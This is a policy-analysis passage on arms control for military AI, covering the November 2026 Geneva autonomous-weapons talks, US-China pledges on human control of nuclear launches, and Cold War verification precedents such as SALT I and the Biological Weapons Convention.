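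The text the group adopted on 4 September is mainly a guide to obeying existing law. Under it, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, restrict where and for how long they operate, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already has rules on most of this.

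### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty point out that international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. An army may not use one that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a program picks the target, and most states must review new weapons before fielding them. An autonomous weapon that cannot comply is therefore already illegal, while banning one that can would take away a lawful weapon and might push armies towards a cruder one. Software also doesn't fire out of fear or revenge, and a drone can break off an attack in its last second if it recognises that a child has appeared.

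In a working paper on 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text because governments could revise it as technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also holds that existing law covers these weapons. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told the UN in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, but "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

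Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law depends on a person knowing what is about to happen. A commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. If the weapon will choose its target hours later and miles away, the commander may not know what it will strike or who will be nearby, and so has little basis for that judgment. Under the September text, responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But after a mistaken attack, the commander can blame the software, the engineers can blame the way the commander used it, and a court may find that neither committed a crime.

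General rules also let each state judge its own compliance. Two governments can both promise to use only weapons that distinguish soldiers from civilians, yet one can accept an error rate a hundred times higher than the other's. A ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence would leave less room for interpretation. Governments wrote specific treaties on mines and chemical weapons partly for this reason, even though general law already applied to both.

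The American argument for flexibility is sound for technical standards, since a testing rule written in 2026 may be outdated by 2030. It is weaker against the ban on targeting people, which doesn't depend on how any particular sensor works. The claim that nobody has shown a need for new limits is hard to assess. In August 2026 experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that there had been no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people. Sceptics can cite this as evidence that there is no problem to solve, though supporters of new limits can argue that there is still time to prevent one.

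Existing law and the ICRC's proposal differ considerably in how they would affect an arms race. Existing law doesn't limit how many autonomous weapons an army owns. The ICRC's proposal would forbid states to develop autonomous weapons that target people, so it would restrain a state that wanted such weapons if that state accepted it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni and ran into trouble within hours. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers. Russia had used a similar tactic in March 2022, when its objections forced the expert group to meet informally. This time the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず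 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents.

Governments had come with very different plans for the expert group.

| Plan | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
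| A compromise in the conference papers | A binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven governments argued that the remaining disagreements should be settled in negotiations rather than another round of discussion. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian's account, reports that this plan failed just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, when an all-night session could not overcome Russian objections. The parties then adopted the option in the last row of the table, under which the group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

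Reports differ on who was responsible. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) also blames Russia, while a swissinfo article excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* singles out the United States among the opponents. The final document doesn't name the opponents. Under the consensus rule, either country alone could have blocked a treaty mandate, so persuading only one of them would not have been enough.

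Switzerland called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots described the result as the lowest common denominator. That verdict is a little harsh. The United States had wanted five years and a text that was non-binding from the start, and it got neither. The group will also now write an instrument instead of a list of elements. But the opponents lost very little when the decision was postponed, because the group must agree on its recommendation by consensus and any of them can object again in 2028.

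Governments are spending little on the effort. The group's ten days of meetings are expected to cost $348,700, and the Convention's small support staff will gain one full-time post.

Supporters quote several figures for the size of the majority, and the totals are lower for firmer commitments. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the Convention's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have at some point favoured a binding treaty. During the conference it counted 98, which the legal news service JURIST describes as states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, though in its own headline the campaign wrote that they support one. Only seven governments signed the proposal to finish within a year.

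### What the landmine and cluster munition treaties changed

A treaty's supporters could go ahead without the states that object, as earlier campaigners did with landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the Convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the Convention, and they finished it within about a year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the Convention's 2006 review conference failed to act. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty.

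The figures below come mainly from Landmine Monitor and Cluster Munition Monitor, annual surveys by campaigners for the two bans.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty adopted | 1997 | 2008 |
| Members today | About 160 | About 110 |
| Stocks that members destroyed | More than 55 million mines | Nearly 1.5 million munitions, holding 179 million small bombs |
| Producing countries | More than 50 once, about a dozen now | About 35 once, 17 now |
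| Recent users outside the treaty | Russia, Myanmar, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Syria, Myanmar |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

Part of the large fall in production would have happened anyway, because the weapons were old or the countries making them had no customers. The lists of current producers also include some countries that only reserve the right to start again.

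Finland is a better test, because it shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and its army valued mines so highly that the country stayed out of the treaty until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines while Russia kept its own. Liberal institutionalism doesn't fully explain this restraint, since nobody had persuaded Finland that Russia would hold back too. Finland seems to have joined mainly to align with its European partners, at a time when war looked unlikely.

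Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led five states that border Russia to leave the mine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, which the treaty does not provide for. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

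Behaviour also changed in some countries that hadn't joined the treaties. The United States banned exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992 and has produced none since 1997. The export ban came five years before the mine ban treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it, though the same public campaign probably encouraged both. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing a shortage of orders and the difficulty of getting export approval. Some European investors had already refused to hold its shares, so stigma may have contributed to the decision.

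The war in Ukraine undid much of this. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions several times from July 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines in November 2024. For about three decades before that, governments had hardly ever admitted to transferring such mines. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine, and neither treaty appears to have affected its conduct.

The great powers have joined some weapons bans, including those on biological and chemical weapons. In 1995 the parties to the Convention adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, which now has 111 members, including the United States, Russia and China. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in 1995, and China, which had been offering a portable one for sale, reportedly stopped making it around 2000. The ICRC cites the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use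 spreads.

The ban on blinding lasers is an example of restraint, but it was easy to accept because armies may still use lasers to dazzle or to guide bombs, and few generals thought that blinding enemy soldiers would win a war. Autonomous drones are much more useful, particularly where jamming cuts the link to an operator.

### A treaty without the largest military powers

The assurance game from the first section helps to explain both Finland's choice in 2012 and its departure. A state in that game holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose a treaty makes arming more costly by *s* points, through lost reputation and strained alliances. Holding back is still worth 4*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, but arming is now worth *p* + 2 − *s*. The state holds back when

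*p* ≥ (2 − *s*)/3.

If *s* is 0.5, the trust the state needs drops from two-thirds to one-half. If *s* is 2, the state holds back even when certain its rival won't, which is roughly what Finland did.

Now suppose the neighbour becomes more dangerous, so that being the only unarmed state is worth −2 instead of 0. A state certain that its rival will arm then holds back only if the stigma, *s*, is at least 4, twice the level that was enough to keep the same state in the treaty in 2012. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a ban that the main rival has not joined can last for years in a quiet region and then collapse in a crisis.

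Japan, which is still undecided, told the UN in May 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement at all. Instead of binding rules, it wanted "effective rules" agreed with the states that possess the technology. 日本時事新聞 finds this position reasonable because North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution and China abstained, and a treaty without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

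Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for some kind of ban while the Chinese military tries to automate nearly every part of warfare. In 2018 China favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. It later described unacceptable autonomous weapons as systems that, among other things, evolve on their own and cannot be switched off. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would require almost no restraint.

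Software also makes the economic pressure weaker than it was for mines. A mine factory that loses its customers has to close or make something else, but a drone company could sell treaty members a version that waits for an operator's approval and sell everyone else the same drone with the approval requirement switched off. Neither the September elements nor the ICRC's proposal solves the problem of how inspectors could tell the two versions apart.

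Still, the opponents' behaviour suggests that they expect a treaty to affect even states that stay out of it. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States and Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. Instead they resisted it, in talks that ran until five in the morning. The United States may fear that allies who joined would refuse to host certain American weapons or operate alongside them, or that a treaty would influence courts, investors and engineers at home. Russia may simply dislike the precedent.

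Michael Horowitz has warned that UN negotiations could drift away from what armies are doing. Hiebert agrees that the great powers won't give up a useful technology, but wants middle powers to write a code of conduct and preserve it until the great powers see its value. That might happen after a disastrous accident, when governments tend to look for a text that already exists. Until then, the code would mainly restrain the middle powers that wrote it and feel safe enough to follow it.

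### Taking the treaty to a vote

The General Assembly could start negotiations that no single state can block. The campaign group Article 36 (2024) has urged governments to use a forum of this kind. The Assembly could also consider policing and human rights, whereas the Convention deals with armed conflict.

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the second led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Support in the First Committee has hardly changed, with 164 votes in 2023 and 163 in 2026, but the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus also voted against the resolution in October 2026.

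None of these resolutions started treaty negotiations, and some governments that voted for them would probably not vote to bypass the Convention. The October text asked the Convention's parties to negotiate, and a government can support that request while knowing that Russia or the United States will block the negotiations.

Two earlier arms treaties that were adopted by majority vote had different results. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. In 2017 a conference set up by the Assembly adopted a ban on nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and none has reduced its arsenal because of it. A ban on autonomous weapons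 would probably fare more like the nuclear ban, since it would also require powerful states to give up weapons they think they need.

Stop Killer Robots points to another route, under Article 8 of the Convention. Any party can propose a negotiating conference, and if a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agree, the secretary-general must convene one that is open to all states. Sixty-six parties have already said they are ready to negotiate on the group's text, which would be enough if they all supported a conference. But Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original Convention, which governments adopted by consensus. Russia could therefore argue that a conference convened by a majority cannot adopt a protocol without Russia's agreement.

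As of early December 2026, no government appears to have started either process. The expert group meets again on 1 March 2027, and states that still hope for American or Chinese participation have a reason to wait for its report in 2028. But armies that spend two more years buying autonomous weapons will have more to give up under a ban.

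## Pledges to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This one-sentence agreement covered a much narrower subject than a treaty on autonomous weapons, which remained out of reach. Until November 2026 it was the only specific promise about military AI that the United States and China had made to each other. It does not limit any weapons, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

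### How the two governments reached one sentence

The United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in July 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pentagon's version from the same year keeps a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons (quoted in Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

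Washington then urged China and Russia to match it. Some observers expected a joint statement when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but the presidents agreed only to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reports that American officials stressed beforehand that US policies were not up for negotiation. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

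In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser during the negotiations, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

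The presidents signed nothing in Lima, but each government published its own summary. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) also says that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese summary, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), included the nuclear sentence but not the one about military AI. A ministry spokesperson published both sentences a few hours later in a list of "common understandings". The nuclear wording matches the American text exactly.

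### What the sentence leaves out

A government could keep the Lima promise and still rely on AI for almost everything that leads up to a launch.

The most worrying omission from these pledges is early warning. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it had malfunctioned and told his superiors. The system didn't use machine learning, but a modern replacement might, and its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are no records of real ones. If such a system falsely reported 200 incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide believed it and ordered retaliation, the president would still have kept the pledge because a human made the decision.

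The same is true of software that recommends a response or ranks the options. The 2022 American wording does cover such software, because it applies to actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. The Lima wording mentions only the decision.

The Lima sentence also doesn't mention delivery systems. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear weapon. Horowitz notes that its status is disputed, but in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. One person might order it to sea and another might order it to attack, with software handling everything in between. The Lima sentence doesn't settle whether anyone must be able to recall the vehicle.

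### Why the promise cost so little

The main attraction of an automatic launch system is that it could retaliate after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter for this purpose. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the order.

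A country whose submarines would survive a first strike has little use for a machine that makes launch decisions, and a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe for that country. Keeping people in charge is therefore its better choice whatever its rival does. This makes the problem much easier than either game in the first section, where a state was always tempted to arm or afraid of being the only one that hadn't. One expert told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023).

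For the same reason, the promise produced little restraint. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* pointed out after Woodside that the United States would not have had to "give up" anything, since it was already committed to human control. In Lima, Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. If he was right, neither government had to abandon a plan to do so. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records that he called the agreement a step in reducing nuclear risk rather than arms control.

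The closest thing to restraint was the United States' decision not to make its new B-21 bomber an uncrewed nuclear aircraft. In 2016 the general in charge of the bomber force explained that he liked having a "man in the loop". That was eight years before the Lima agreement, so the agreement can't have caused the decision.

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would be a greater sacrifice for a government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation. Autocrats may also like a system with fewer officers who could disobey a launch order. The countries with the most reason to make such a pledge may therefore be the least willing to do so.

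### China's refusal in Seoul and the vote at the UN

Two months before Lima, China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI, which contained a broader version of the same promise. The main statements differ in how much they would keep under human control.

| Statement | What stays under human control | Position of the nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Britain and France have similar policies |
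| Seoul summit, September 2024 | "All actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons | The US, Britain and France endorsed it; China did not |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The US and China |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole system of nuclear command, control and communications | None voted for it |

When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed Beijing's mind, Sullivan replied that only the Chinese could explain their decision. The narrower wording is one plausible explanation. China may have been willing to promise that a person would give the order, but not to accept conditions on the software that informs that person. It may also have preferred an agreement between two equals to a text drafted at a summit of mostly Western-aligned states. Sullivan later told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see American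 proposals for limits as a trap. This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but it fits China's behaviour in Geneva.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of resolution 80/23, goes furthest, demanding human control and oversight of the entire network that warns of attacks and carries launch orders. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice and to tell other states about them where security allows. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

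The resolution cites the Lima understanding and the French and British policy with approval, yet the four governments behind them did not support it. France and Britain had already accepted human control of actions that inform a decision, so they were probably not voting to keep the option of automation. RSIS thinks the votes reflect the same reluctance to accept outside conditions that kept a nuclear pledge out of the A Coruña text. The United States objected to the companion resolution on grounds of sovereignty, and that objection would apply even more strongly to nuclear command. The nuclear powers may also have disliked the resolution's statement that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war.

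Russia has the most consistent record of opposition. The organisers of the Seoul summit excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, but it had already resisted similar language elsewhere, and it voted against the resolution. Horowitz lists the United States, China, Britain and France, but not Russia, as having promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia's reasons may be partly military. Its conventional forces are weaker than America's, so it may expect to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers as well as Poseidon.

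### Whether a promise nobody can check tells a rival anything

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and the listener can't check it. A listener can still learn from it as long as at least some of the people who could lie would prefer not to.

Suppose the US government is unsure whether a machine in China could launch nuclear weapons on its own. The invented numbers below show how well China does in each case.

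| The truth in Beijing | Washington believes people decide | Washington believes a machine can launch |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | 3 | 1 |
| A machine can launch, and Beijing wants to frighten its rival with it | 0 | 2 |
| A machine can launch, and Beijing wants to hide it | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, Beijing wants to be believed, because an alarmed Washington might put more of its own forces on alert. In the second, Beijing built the machine to deter an attack, which works only if others know about it, so Beijing would not promise human control. In the third, Beijing falsely promises human control.

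If Washington is 80 per cent sure that humans make another state's nuclear launch decisions, and thinks half of the governments that had given those decisions to a machine would falsely promise that they hadn't, hearing the promise should raise its confidence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. If it thinks all of them would make the false promise, its confidence should stay at 80 per cent.

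The Soviet Perimeter system suggests that a state could realistically hide an automated launch system. Researchers still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, so Moscow can hardly have publicized it. The Lima promise is therefore only weak evidence about Chinese launch procedures.

The long negotiation may have been more informative. If agreeing with Washington really did risk annoying Moscow, China took a small diplomatic risk for the sentence, and governments don't usually do that for something they consider worthless. But taking that risk mostly shows that China was willing to deal with the United States on AI. It is weak evidence of how China would launch its missiles, and no evidence of how many drones or missiles it intends to build.

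A public promise might also restrain officials within a government, since anyone who proposed an automatic launch system would have to explain why the president should break the promise. This would work only if the next president cared about the promise. Sullivan was asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry the agreement forward, and he answered, "No, obviously not."

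### Two views of AI and nuclear stability

Horowitz argues that both the optimists and the pessimists could be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later learn what it can do. For early warning, the period of too much trust is the most dangerous.

Optimists have good reasons to think armed forces will be careful. Generals want weapons that work, and leaders don't want to lose control of a nuclear war. AI could even make a mistaken launch less likely, because a president would have more time to question a warning if software recognised a missile launch sooner. On this view, the Lima sentence records what sensible governments would do anyway, so it is credible but changes little.

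Sceptics worry about how much control the human really has. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A duty officer whose warning program has been right for ten years may make the same errors. An agreement on human involvement in early warning, which Horowitz suggests as a possible next step, would address this problem more directly than the Lima sentence.

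Conventional military AI could also weaken the pledge. Drones and undersea sensors linked by software might one day help an attacker find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon, because launchers move before a strike arrives and underwater communication is difficult. But a government that feared losing its missiles would have more reason to want an automatic response, and the pledge does not slow the build-up of conventional military AI that might cause that fear.

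### The talks of 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue on AI, but says it showed little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when the American and Chinese governments became alarmed by the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems. Officials from both countries quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

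When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that both leaders had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still used "AI", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

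MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-China dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. This might avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, but it would also leave most military questions to the two presidents, who took up a major one almost immediately.

On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding at their meeting in Shenzhen (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

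These two phrases describe very different promises. If a human must take part in every military decision, neither country could use the autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows the Pentagon to approve. If the rule covers only major actions, it might forbid a machine from starting a war but allow a drone boat to sink whatever missile boats it finds. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. These reports also rely on Bessent's account, whereas after Lima both governments published the same sentence within a day.

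## Verifying limits: two Cold War treaties and proposals for AI

Neither Washington nor Beijing can check the other's promise about nuclear launches. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms agreements, only one of which they could verify. The agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) capped missile launchers, which satellites could count. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on an enormous scale. The limits on launchers held up much better, but both countries kept racing to build warheads, which SALT I did not limit.

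### SALT I and missiles with several warheads

President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, limited the United States to the 1,054 intercontinental missile silos it already had and the Soviet Union to 1,618. It also capped submarine missile launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

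Each government was to check the other by "national technical means of verification", according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. In practice this meant mainly satellites. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carried. In August 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets.

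In *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, Norris, Arkin and Cochran estimated both countries' forces year by year. The table adds up their figures for missiles on land and in submarines, the weapons that SALT I covered.

| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,047 | 1,029 |
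| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |

Between 1972 and 1980 the number of launchers changed fairly little, while American missile warheads increased by three-quarters and Soviet ones more than tripled. The Pentagon's published totals, which include bombers, are lower than those of Norris and colleagues but show the same trend.

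The American warhead total had already more than doubled by the end of 1972, so SALT I did not start the race in warheads. It did not restrain American launchers either, since their number had not changed since 1967. Its effect on the Soviet Union is harder to judge. The Soviet Union stopped adding land-based missiles soon after signing and later retired some of them, while adding launchers at sea, as the agreement allowed. But its yearly additions on land had already fallen from 308 in 1970 to 36 in 1972, so it may have been close to finishing its land-based buildup anyway.

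The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the Pentagon's own history, is harsher, concluding that the limits made the arms race worse because they left out MIRVs and expressly allowed modernisation. It also points out that MIRVs give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use its whole force to destroy 500 enemy missiles. With three warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 by firing 667, and keep 333.

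American officials had reasons to leave these gaps. The Soviet Union got more launchers because the United States led in warheads and accuracy, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the talks on condition that research on new offensive weapons continued. This seems to fit Mearsheimer's prediction that strong states will not let an agreement cover the systems they plan to build. The American lead didn't last. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how the Soviet Union fitted its missiles with MIRVs and the United States responded with a massive build-up in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

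The other SALT I agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, is better evidence of restraint. It limited each country to 200 interceptors, later 100, and satellites could detect the large radars that missile defences needed. The United States abandoned a partly built site in Montana and completed only one, in North Dakota, which it closed in 1976. High costs and doubts about whether the system would work made these decisions easier. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

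### The end of New START

Later treaties let inspectors examine the missiles themselves, so negotiators could limit warheads as well. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each could have up to 1,550 warheads on deployed weapons, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to Good Authority's *Good to know*. In 1987 each superpower had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. The two warhead figures are not strictly comparable, because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War.

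Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START* that neither Russia nor the United States now faces any limit on its nuclear stockpile. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year, but without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that President Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never responded before the deadline.

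Trump said on the day New START expired that he wanted a new and better treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* gave a slightly more hopeful account, citing reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but described both as seemingly ready to deploy more weapons. No successor treaty appears to have taken effect since.

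### The Biological Weapons Convention

SALT I did not limit warheads, but the ban on biological weapons has no similar gap. According to the United Nations (2025), parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire such weapons and to destroy any they have. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so the convention did not cause that decision.

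The Soviet Union signed the convention but expanded its programme. Before the ban took effect in March 1975, it had launched a secret project, codenamed FERMENT, to develop weapons using genetic engineering, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation with thousands of staff. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes the country in the last years of the Cold War as "undoubtedly a biowarfare superpower".

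Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect Soviet facilities. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute over the cause lasted more than a decade. Insiders eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected in 1989, and Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, revealed more in 1992. *Nuclear blindness* reports that the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993, and that Western experts had been unable to visit some military facilities.

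Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the ban began. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, if each round lasts a year and cheating takes that long to discover, restraint holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.95, and few governments are that patient.

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports that 106 states filed one in 2023, the first time the number had passed 100, and 113 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 60 per cent of the 189 states that were party to the convention in August 2025. By the middle of that month, 101 had filed for 2025.

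A higher rate would not show whether anyone is cheating. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the declarations are not detailed enough to assess compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, add that their accuracy is in doubt and that many are not public. Governments have been discussing verification again in a working group that reports to a review conference in 2027. The group had only five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

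### Vaynman and Volpe's two tests

Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, yet states have managed to limit missiles and warships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two tests to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. The first is whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, they need to look more closely to catch a violation. The second is how many uses the technology has across the armed forces and the economy. The more it has, the more an inspector learns about things the agreement doesn't cover.

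| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: no limits agreed |

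The bottom right corner is the "dead zone", where inspectors would need to see a great deal and governments would risk the most by letting them. Biotechnology has been there since the 1950s. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it has no inspections. Nuclear inspectors can examine a reactor or an enrichment plant closely without learning much about the host's tanks and aircraft, which is partly why governments let them in.

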